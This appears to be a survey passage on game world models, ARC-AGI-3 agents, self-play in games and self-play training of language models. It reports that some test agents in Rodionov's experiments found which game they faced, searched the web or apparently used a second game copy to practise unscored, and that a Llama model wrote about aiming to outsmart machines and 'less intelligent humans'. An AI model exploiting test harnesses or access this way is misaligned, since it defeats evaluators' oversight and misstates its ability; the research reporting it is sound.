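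In the five games without hidden information, the programs were correct, and searching with them worked about as well as searching with the true rules. The results were much worse for gin rummy, in which a hand ends with several stages of scoring. After 500 calls to Gemini, the program's transition accuracy was still only 84%, or 79% on new games. (A table in the same paper gives 78% and 75%.) The system nevertheless beat Gemini, which Lehrach and colleagues attribute to Gemini being a very weak player that often forfeited.

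These results show that a language model can play better by writing a program and using it to search for moves than by choosing moves directly. They are weak evidence that it can learn rules from observation, because Gemini received the rules in English and mostly had to translate them into Python, with five sample games to catch its mistakes.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a single-author preprint, asked models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family to write programs from sample games, without the written rules. For an enlarged version of noughts and crosses, two of five attempts passed all the tests, apparently because the model remembered the rules. None of the five attempts at a new chess variant passed, nor did any at Trike, a little-known board game.

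### A rule that the tests missed

When complete written rules were available, passing the tests was a good sign that a program for a small game was correct. Aguilar Martín checked one program for noughts and crosses against all 5,478 positions that can occur and found no error that could affect play. But a program that lacks a rule can still pass every test if the sample games never involved that rule.

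To show this, Aguilar Martín used one of Lehrach and colleagues' new games, a form of chess on a 5 × 5 board in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general, and added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides about 2.5% of games between players that move at random, but about half of games between players that use search.

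A hand-written program without the extra rule then played 2,400 games against an opponent that searched with the true rules. It scored 40.4%, counting draws as half a win, while a player with the true rules scored 49.5% against the same opponent. The incomplete program was right about more than 98% of the positions its search visited, but its errors came in positions that decided games.

Programs written by GPT-5.4 mini did worse still when the instructions left out the extra rule. Nine of 20 passed every test, each because the rule never came up in the sample games. These nine scored 34.5%, compared with a fair baseline of 49.9%. When the instructions included the rule, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%.

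Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the harm to expect from a rule that the written description omits:

harm = cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ

The cost is the drop in win rate caused by lacking the rule, here 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091. The rarity is the probability that a random game reveals the rule, here about 0.025, and N is the number of sample games. Each game has a probability of 0.975 of not revealing the rule, so for 5 and 100 sample games

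harm = 0.091 × 0.975⁵ = 0.091 × 0.881 ≈ 0.080

harm = 0.091 × 0.975¹⁰⁰ = 0.091 × 0.080 ≈ 0.007

With five sample games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, nearly all of the harm remains. A hundred sample games remove most of it, but only because this rule isn't extremely rare. If an equally important rule came up in one random game in a thousand, a hundred sample games would still leave a harm of 0.082.

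The formula assumes that the tests reject a faulty program whenever the sample reveals the missing rule. The language model may still fail to write a correct one. Aguilar Martín gave two GPT-5.4 models of different sizes up to 200 sample games, with fresh games for each repair, and none of the 120 resulting programs contained the rule. The error messages had omitted the correct results, so the models had little chance of inferring what the rule did. Aguilar Martín fixed this and reran the experiment, but all 12 new programs still lacked the rule, although nine had almost everything else right.

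When the written description included the rule, however, the model programmed it correctly on the first attempt. Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translate rules rather than infer them. The evidence comes from one added rule in one game and one family of models.

Tests based on skilled play can at least detect such a gap. In Beacon, a small hidden-information game that Aguilar Martín built for the purpose, a faulty function passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. Replacing one random game with a skilled player's game produced four failed checks. This remedy needs a player that already has the true rules, so it can't be used when the rules are unknown. An agent that learns while it plays can instead test its program on its own games, which reach new parts of the environment as it improves.

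### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of games designed to test this kind of learning. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo the last action. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or what counts as winning. A game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing happens between actions, so quick reactions don't help.

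The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and similarities to existing games. A player needs only basic ideas, such as the idea that objects persist, move and collide. The foundation also ran automated checks to ensure that random play would complete a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, although random play can be enough to complete the introductory levels.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level,

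level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human standard. The human figure comes from ten members of the public who tried the game for the first time. The foundation ranks those who completed the level by their number of actions and takes a person near the middle. If this person needed 10 actions and an AI system needs 100, the system scores (10/100)² = 1% for the level.

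Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1 and level 3 counts three times as much. Suppose a game has five levels and an agent completes the first three with twice as many actions as the human. Each of these levels scores 0.25, so the score for the game is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 0.10, or 10%. If the agent had used as few actions as the human, it would have scored 40%. A low score can therefore mean that an agent solved few levels or that it solved them with too many actions.

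The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. A game qualified if at least two of the ten people completed all its levels, so the figure does not mean that every person can solve every game.

### From below 1% to nearly 100%

The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 others private. The private games are harder and use different mechanics, and the foundation tests commercial AI models on half of them. At the release in March 2026, the models had no tools and were told only that they were playing a game and should win. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, in the rescored results the foundation published in April.

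Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% on 24 July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), also from ARC Prize, reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra from 3 September. The model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% on a setup that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context (the text and images a model can take into account at once). ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

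Since the model was the same in both tests, the extra 37 points came from the software around it. A single screen has 4,096 cells, and *ARC-AGI-3* notes that a plain record of past screens soon fills a model's context. Astra could evidently work out nearly all the games when it was able to keep track of what it had seen. It is unknown how much of its skill comes from training on similar games. The foundation had already concluded that this kind of training probably contributed to high scores on its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not the companies intended it.

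Software written with particular games in mind can also raise scores without making a model better at learning new ones. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with software that researchers at Duke University had built around it. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. The foundation therefore does not accept scores on the public games as evidence of general progress. However, most published results for agents that write their own world models are on those public games.

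### Agents that revise their own rules

WorldCoder needs someone to specify which objects the environment contains. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) extends WorldCoder's method so that the agent finds the objects itself, as ARC-AGI-3 requires. The agent keeps notes in plain English about objects, rules and possible goals, and writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do. When a prediction fails, the agent stops its plan, collects related examples and repairs the program. The repaired program has to reproduce the recorded changes and rewards.

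OPINE-World also counts what has followed each action on each type of object, and uses these counts to decide what to try next. For an action with m possible effects, it estimates the probability of each effect as

q = (1 + times this effect followed) / (m + times the action was tried)

It then measures uncertainty by how evenly these probabilities are spread, from 0 when one effect is certain to 1 when all effects are equally likely. Suppose clicking a red tile can either turn it blue or do nothing. Before the agent has tried it, each effect has a probability of 1/2 and the uncertainty is 1. After ten clicks that all turn the tile blue, the probabilities are 11/12 and 1/12, and the uncertainty falls to about 0.41.

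If five clicks turn the tile blue and five do nothing, the uncertainty is still 1. The agent assumes the game involves no chance, so it concludes from the mixed results that its description of the situation leaves something out, such as the colour of the neighbouring tile. It then looks for a difference between the situations that led to each outcome. Without this step, the agent's score fell by 20 percentage points. The complete system raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the public games from 1.5% to 78.4% and solved 20 of the 25 games.

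A program that reproduces everything an agent has seen can still be wrong about situations the agent hasn't seen. *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a box that stops whenever it reaches a wall, in a game where every wall so far has been in column 7. "A box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" fit the agent's observations equally well, but they predict different outcomes once a wall appears in another column. A learner that only watches recordings had the same problem with the torch and the barrel, but an agent in the game can test the rules by pushing a box.

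Zhao and colleagues' agent writes a numbered rulebook in English and translates it into code. It accepts new code only if the language model judges that the code follows the rulebook and running the code on the recorded actions reproduces every cell of every recorded screen. The language model also favors short rulebooks, since a general rule about walls is more likely to hold on the next level than a list of special cases. In an extended version, the agent alternates between several rulebooks that fit the same record, so that it is less likely to avoid situations that would disprove one of them.

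The version with one rulebook completed every level of the 25 public games with 44% of the actions humans needed. Zhao and colleagues also tried their method on Atari Pong. The agent used its learned model to build a controller that won all three test games 21–0 without further calls to the language model.

### Whether the program itself helps

Agents like these combine a strong language model with a program, a memory and a set of checks, so their scores do not show which part matters. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of one agent. The first had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program that simulates the game and plans moves. The third was regularly prompted to simplify its program, and the fourth also had to check the program by replaying the recorded actions.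 All four could write and run short pieces of code at any time.

Each version played the 25 public games once with each of two OpenAI models at two levels of reasoning effort:

| Model and effort | Description only | With program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
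| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring a program helped in only one of the four settings. The version with replay checks scored highest in all four, but its lead was sometimes less than two points, and it used far more computation. It also received ready-made templates and testing tools, which may account for part of its advantage. With one run per game, small differences could be due to chance. Changing the model or its effort usually mattered more than changing the agent version.

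Rodionov later tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At its highest effort, the version with checks completed every public level and scored about 99%. The version with only a written description also completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human standard. A capable model can therefore solve these games without maintaining a program, although the checks still helped at lower effort. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so its training data may have included them.

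Using GPT-5.4, which predates the benchmark's release, Rodionov's agents solved between 5 and 12 of the 25 games, depending on the version and the effort. They must have inferred some rules that nobody had given them, so the failures of the same family of models in Aguilar Martín's experiment probably reflect the task and the method as well as the models' abilities. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 can choose its own experiments and often can't finish a level until it understands a rule. In the chess variant, the models only received recorded games and error messages, and a program without the missing rule still got nearly every move right.

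These agents also need careful supervision during testing. In Rodionov's earlier experiments, the test software revealed enough for an agent to find out which game it was playing, search the web or start a second copy of the game to practise without being scored. In one clear case, an agent got information it should not have had, and in another case, an agent appeared to use a second copy. Rodionov closed these routes before the experiments in the table.

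### How people approach the same games

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues published recordings of people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public games. The study covers 144 completed games by 64 people and compares them mainly with 119 successful games by language-model agents, including OPINE-World.

People relied on rough descriptions of rules more often than the agents did, in 50% of human games compared with 14% of the agents' games. One player noticed that an enemy followed her path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how many moves behind it was. An agent playing the same game recorded an enemy's route as five exact row coordinates and worked out that a round trip took eight moves.

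Both groups spent about half of their information-seeking actions testing a specific idea. People spent 41% of these actions exploring without any idea of what would happen, compared with 11% for the agents. On average, people first showed that they understood a rule 91 actions after it first took effect, and agents after 24. Once they understood all the main rules of a level, people needed another 95 actions to finish it, and agents needed 49.

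The study recorded 593 wrong conclusions for the agents and 15 for people, and both groups corrected about three quarters of them. The difference in numbers is hard to interpret because agents write down their beliefs in notes and code, while a person may hold a wrong belief without mentioning it. GPT-5.6 Sol also did much of the classification, although Liu and colleagues checked 100 judgements about when a player understood a rule and found 97 correct. The study analysed only completed games, so it reveals little about why people or agents fail.

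### What the language model already knows

Both people and agents used knowledge from outside the games. Liu and colleagues found comparisons with something familiar in 26% of the human games and 22% of the agents'. One agent recognised that a game resembled peg solitaire, and another compared a game to the electronic puzzle Lights Out. The agents recognised 7% to 11% of rules before those rules first took effect, compared with 4% for people.

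The agents have this knowledge because their language models learned from enormous amounts of human text and code. Nobody showed them how to play these particular games, but they are far from free of human data by the definition used for AlphaGo Zero and MuZero. An ARC-AGI-3 agent may need only a few hundred actions where MuZero needs millions of games, but it starts with knowledge of what walls, keys and enemies usually do.

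A system without this background won a preview contest in 2025, before the full release. It was an image-processing network that learned from its own play which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games and won mostly by trying a large number of actions. The contest used different games from the later tests, so the scores are not comparable.

Few of the program-writing systems use self-play. Lehrach and colleagues take their sample games from random players, and their search in the finished program starts afresh at every move without training a policy. The ARC-AGI-3 agents play games with no opponent and keep the language model's weights fixed. They record what they learn in notes and programs for the current game.

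A finished program could still serve as a simulator for training. Lehrach and colleagues tried this as an alternative to search, training a policy with a standard reinforcement learning method inside the programs Gemini had written. An AlphaZero-style system could also play millions of games against itself in such a program, but it would learn to win under the program's rules, including any that the language model got wrong.

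## When self-play improves strategy and when it stalls

AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player through self-play, without the oscillation that earlier research had suggested. Self-play has worked less well in other games. Game theory gives strong reasons to expect it to succeed when two players have exactly opposed interests, but much weaker reasons when a game involves partners, allies or more than two sides.

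### Why two opposed players are the best case

In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average result when she uses strategy x and her opponent uses y. If x\* and y\* form an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, then for every y

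u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*)

If the first player plays x\* and some strategy y gave her less than y\* does, y would give her opponent more. The opponent would then want to switch to y, so x\* and y\* would not be an equilibrium. Playing x\* therefore guarantees the first player at least the equilibrium result against any opponent. If the players take turns going first, that result averages out to a draw, so an equilibrium player cannot lose on average.

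A learner doesn't need human data in such games because one strategy is safe against all opponents, however they play. The *exploitability* of a strategy measures how far it falls short of this safety. It is the amount that the best possible opponent gains beyond the equilibrium result.

A safe strategy can still lose single games, and it may win less against weak players than another strategy would. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares that their own pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a position in which a gamble wins immediately at least half the time against any opponent, but loses three points of material, about the value of a bishop, if it fails. The gamble is probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but a quiet endgame would be a surer way to beat a weak one. The paper's program,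 Obscuro, always tries to play an equilibrium strategy and doesn't adjust to its opponent.

The guarantee also depends on training reaching an equilibrium, which self-play does not ensure. The inequality covers every strategy y, including absurd ones, but a learner that plays itself plays against only strategies like its own.

### Going round in circles

Rock-paper-scissors shows how self-play can fail to settle. Suppose a learner always trains to beat its latest version. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. The fourth version is no better than the first, even though each version always beats the one before it.

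Now suppose the learner instead picks the move that does best against the whole record of past play, and when two moves are equally good, switches to the one it wasn't playing. Starting with rock, it plays paper twice, then scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on. The totals even out:

| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent could gain per round against this mix |
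|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/6 |
| 15 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1/15 |
| 96 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 1/96 |

The shares approach one third each, which is the equilibrium. George Brown proposed this procedure, called *fictitious play*, in 1951. The learner's next move is still predictable, so only the average strategy is safe, and playing it means picking moves at random in those proportions. With a neural network, averaging over thousands of past versions takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to get the same effect with less.

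### AlphaStar's league

In the real-time video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. An early attack can beat a player who invests in the economy, a strong defence can beat the early attack, and investing in the economy can beat a player who overspends on defence. DeepMind's AlphaStar (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019) dealt with such cycles by training in a league of opponents.

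The league kept frozen copies of earlier agents. The main agents played against themselves and against these copies, and more often against the copies they had trouble with. One rule weighted each opponent by (1 − w)², where w is the agent's win rate against it. An opponent the agent beats 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.01, and one it beats half the time gets 0.25, so the harder opponent comes up 25 times as often. If an agent forgets how to stop an early attack, it therefore soon faces many opponents that use one.

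Other agents, called exploiters, were trained only to find weaknesses. Some played solely against the current main agents, and others against the whole league. They didn't have to be good all-round players, since one trick that worked was enough to force the main agents to learn to counter it.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official ladder, but it used human data. The agents started by imitating recorded human games, and the exploiters regularly went back to that starting point, so the variety in the league came partly from human play.

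Training a league takes a lot of compute, and some games don't seem to need one. Generals.io is a simpler real-time strategy game where players also see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent with plain self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, rewarding it only for winning. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In a conference abstract with the same title, Straka and Schmid list imitating human play and training against a population of agents among the methods they dropped.

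### Damping the cycle in Stratego

Stratego adds hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways and learns the identity of an enemy piece only when that piece fights. A player who always hides the flag in the same corner will lose to anyone who notices, so good play has to be unpredictable. Because every bluff changes the value of other bluffs, ordinary self-play tends to cycle through strategies without improving.

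The remedy is to make each change of strategy less extreme. Training subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy ρ. For a single decision, the best compromise between value and closeness to ρ gives each action a probability proportional to

ρ(a) × exp(Q(a) / α)

where Q is the action's value and α sets the strength of the penalty. In rock-paper-scissors, let ρ be one third for each move and α be 1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the values of rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and −1, so the learner plays them 24%, 67% and 9% of the time, where an undamped learner would switch completely to paper. Its reply to that mixture gives no move more than 47%, and the next reply no more than 39%. The swings die away, and the learner settles at one third each.

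In most games, the penalty also shifts the point where play settles away from the equilibrium, so designers have to correct for this shift. DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, used a method from this family without search. It was still weaker than the best humans, but DeepMind (2022) reported that it reached the all-time top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it also won nearly every match against existing Stratego programs.

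Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) overtook them with a program called Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Its training starts with a strong penalty and large updates, then gradually reduces both. Reducing the penalty too slowly leaves play underdeveloped, while reducing it too fast brings quick improvement at first but makes the program predictable and often easy to exploit.

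Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos also searches before each move. A network trained on games in which the true pieces are known predicts what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. The program plays out each candidate move under many such predictions, averages the results, and makes one more damped update to its policy for the current decision only. It then draws its move at random from the updated policy.

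In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the world championship. Training cost a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues estimate that its computing cost was about 1/500 of DeepNash's and that it took about 1/30 as many self-play games. In a faster version of the game with eight pieces per side, a program built the same way won four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players.

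The match with Niemeijer also tested whether the program could be exploited. He played it over three weeks, knew that it would not adapt to him, and earned extra money for every win. But it is hard for a person to find a hidden weakness in 20 games, and in Go, millions of games had not been enough to find one.

### An adversary that beats KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, trains much as AlphaZero did and plays at the level of top professionals even without search. Before 2022, there were arguments that such a program should be hard to exploit. Self-play tends to expose weaknesses that are easy to find, and some researchers expected cycles to become rare at high levels of skill in games like Go.

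To test this, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an *adversary*, a program trained only to beat one fixed version of KataGo. It learned from its own moves in games against KataGo. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires running the network but not seeing its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game, so it first played early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

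The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the corrected version of KataGo, leads the program into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. With 4,096 simulations per move, the original KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With 10 million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

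Human amateurs beat the adversary, so it is not a strong Go player, but people can learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against four more Go programs.

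### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 simulations.

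Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. The first was a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The second was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that the program judges whether a group of stones is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. The team therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

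New adversaries beat all of them:

| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gives up a dead group, then revives it | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
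| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the first of these attacks, KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives the moves the rule forbids as input.

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained adversary that won 81% of games in the table won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 simulations. After the arms race, KataGo also reliably beat every adversary it had trained against, as long as it searched a little. But what it had learned about one kind of ring did not carry over well to the next, even though the different rings look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy to defend. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work, although finding the attacks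 took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them.

Pelrine could give KataGo a head start of nine stones and still win with the ring, but KataGo remains extremely strong in normal play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against it with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. He chose this handicap because he thought humans could not beat AI in an even game, as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He lost the first game after an unusual second move by KataGo made a month of preparation useless. He won the other two, the last by 11.5 points, with play that The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes as calm and territorial.

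### Positions that self-play does not correct

KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, so these losses come from misjudged positions rather than a faulty world model. In games it loses to the ring, it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

Self-play corrects a misjudgement only if one side punishes it. Suppose Black has a ring of stones that White could surround, but the network playing both sides wrongly evaluates the ring as safe. White doesn't attack it, so the ring survives and Black wins, which seems to confirm the evaluation. More games of this kind would not correct the error. An opponent that evaluated the ring differently would attack it and expose the mistake.

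More search helps only partly, because the same network guides the search. KataGo may need very many simulations before it finds the capture.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, because the vision transformer, trained only on its own games, had it too, but they have not proved this. A much deeper transformer or another design might avoid the problem. Both research teams suggest trying a league, but nobody has yet shown that one would prevent it. The attacks also rely on the defender never changing. A program that kept learning during a match might stop losing to the same trick, as a human player would.

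### Partners with different habits

The guarantee for equilibrium play does not extend to games where players have to cooperate. Such a game can have several equilibria, and a player who follows one may do badly with a partner who follows another.

In the card game Hanabi, a team builds stacks of cards in the right order. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and may give only limited hints, so good teams agree on extra meanings for the hints. A hint about red might mean "play your newest card" in one team and "keep that card" in another. Either convention works if the whole team uses it. If a game leaves room for ten such choices, each with two equally good options, two players who learned separately have a (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of agreeing on all ten.

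Self-play never reveals whether a program's conventions work with other partners, because its copy follows the same ones. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues paired strong Hanabi programs with others trained by the same method from different random starting points. A program that scored about 24 of 25 points with its own copy scored fewer than 3 with these new partners. They then swapped the colours at random between partners during training, so that a convention based on a particular colour could not work. This greatly improved scores with new partners without any human data, but it removes only arbitrary choices that come from a symmetry in the rules. Ataraxos also set new Hanabi records for two to five players, but such records measure how well a team plays when its members learned together.

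Diplomacy is a board game that combines cooperation and conflict. Seven players write down their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time, and nobody can get far without help from a neighbour. Even in the version without messages, players signal their intentions through their moves and have habits about whom to support and when to retaliate.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied self-play without human data to both a two-player variant of Diplomacy and the full seven-player game. In the two-player variant, the agent became better than humans, as theory would suggest. In the full game, it learned a style that did not fit with that of agents trained on human games, and it did poorly when the other six players were such agents. The researchers concluded that self-play alone may not be enough to reach superhuman level in the full game.

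*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), by members of the same group, brought human data back. It used the kind of penalty that damps cycles in Stratego, but its reference policy ρ was a network that imitated human players, whereas the one for Ataraxos's moves is close to random. For example, if people choose a supportive move 90% of the time and a selfish one 10%, and the agent estimates their values at 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives the selfish move a probability of 23% with α at 0.1 and 94% with α at 0.02. A larger α strengthens the penalty and keeps the agent's play, and its expectations of other players, close to human habits, while a smaller α lets the agent follow its own estimates, which are reliable only if the others behave as it expects.

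Two versions of this agent played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than every human who played more than two games. Human game records gave AlphaGo good moves to start from, whereas the Diplomacy agent used them to learn which of many workable conventions the other players were likely to follow. It could not have learned this by playing against itself.

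## Self-play in language models

A Go program can learn by playing against itself using only the rules, which determine the position after each move and the winner at the end. Reasoning problems in mathematics or programming have no second player, so researchers create two roles. A *setter* writes problems and a *solver* tries to solve them, usually with the same language model or copies of it in both roles. A *verifier*, a program or procedure that decides whether an answer is correct, determines the solver's reward. The setter's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds.

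The guarantee for two players with exactly opposed interests does not cover most of these systems, because the setter is rewarded most when the solver succeeds only some of the time. A setter can also write almost anything, including nonsense, while an opponent in Go can only make legal moves.

### Three kinds of coding task

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model both to propose and to solve problems about short Python programs. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output the program returns, and the solver has to work out whichever part is missing. For example, a program that reverses a list and then removes the first item turns the input [3, 1, 2] into the output [1, 3].

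- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input. Both [3, 1, 2] and [3, 1, 7] are correct, since both give [1, 3].
- In *induction*, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python tests this program on further examples that the solver has not seen, so a program that only lists the visible answers fails.

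For the first two kinds, the model is given some of its earlier problems and writes a different program and input. Python runs the program to get the correct output. The system discards the problem if the program crashes, uses packages that could damage the computer, or gives different outputs in two runs.

The solver then attempts the remaining problems, and Python checks its answers. A correct answer receives a reward of 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. Training updates the model on its work in both roles, and the next round begins.

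If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the setter's reward for a valid problem is

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

If the solver attempts each problem eight times, the setter earns 0 for a problem that the solver never solves or always solves, 1 − 4/8 = 0.5 for one it solves four times, and 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 for one it solves once. Zhao and colleagues reason that the solver learns little from problems it always or never solves. They describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the setter earns the most for problems that are almost too hard for the solver.

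### What Absolute Zero gained

The researchers tested the trained models on three sets of programming problems and six of mathematics problems. Most of the starting models were versions of Qwen2.5 that had received extra training on code. Qwen2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Starting model | Code, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5% → 31.6% | 3.4% → 6.8% |
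| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 51.2% → 54.9% | 18.8% → 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 43.0% |

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% on code and mathematics, 1.8 points more than the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. The gain in mathematics is the more surprising, since the model had practised only on programs. But a model trained on human-selected problems still scored higher in mathematics, at 45.8%.

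Learning to set problems contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only to solve problems, its average score was 45.4%, compared with 46.8% when it was trained to set them too. The score dropped more, to 43.8%, when the setter no longer saw earlier problems, and to 43.3% when the solver practised only deduction. Varied problems with reliable answers apparently mattered more than a skilled setter.

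In the run with Llama, the researchers noticed worrying passages in the model's written reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". In one, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few such passages are weak evidence that training gave the model this aim, since language models can write things they picked up from human text. But the reward did not discourage such passages, because Python checked only the answer, not the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

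### When no program can check the answer

Absolute Zero works because Python can check every answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied the idea to mathematics problems in ordinary language, which Python can't check in this way. They trained one copy of a model to set problems and another to solve them, and took the solver's most common answer to each problem as correct. If six of ten attempts give 12 and four give 14, the system treats 12 as the right answer.

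The setter's reward depends on p, the share of attempts that give the most common answer:

reward = 1 − 2 |p − ½|

This reward is 1 when half of the attempts agree and 0 when they all do. Unlike the reward in Absolute Zero, it is highest at 50%, but it measures agreement, and attempts can agree on a wrong answer.

According to the project page for *R-Zero*, three rounds of self-play raised the average mathematics score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 49.2% to 54.7%. The first round accounted for 4.2 points of the 5.5-point gain. Training on problems from an untrained setter raised the score by 2.7 points. A smaller model continued to improve slightly in mathematics, but its average over all subjects fell in the third round.

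Many requests, such as those for advice, have no single correct answer, so Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, scored responses with a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which responses people would prefer. In the first version of their system, the setter's reward was the solver's with the sign reversed. This makes the game zero-sum, but it also rewards the setter most for impossible requests. After 1,500 training steps, one of the setter's requests was for a new programming language, including a compiler, in under 1,000 characters.

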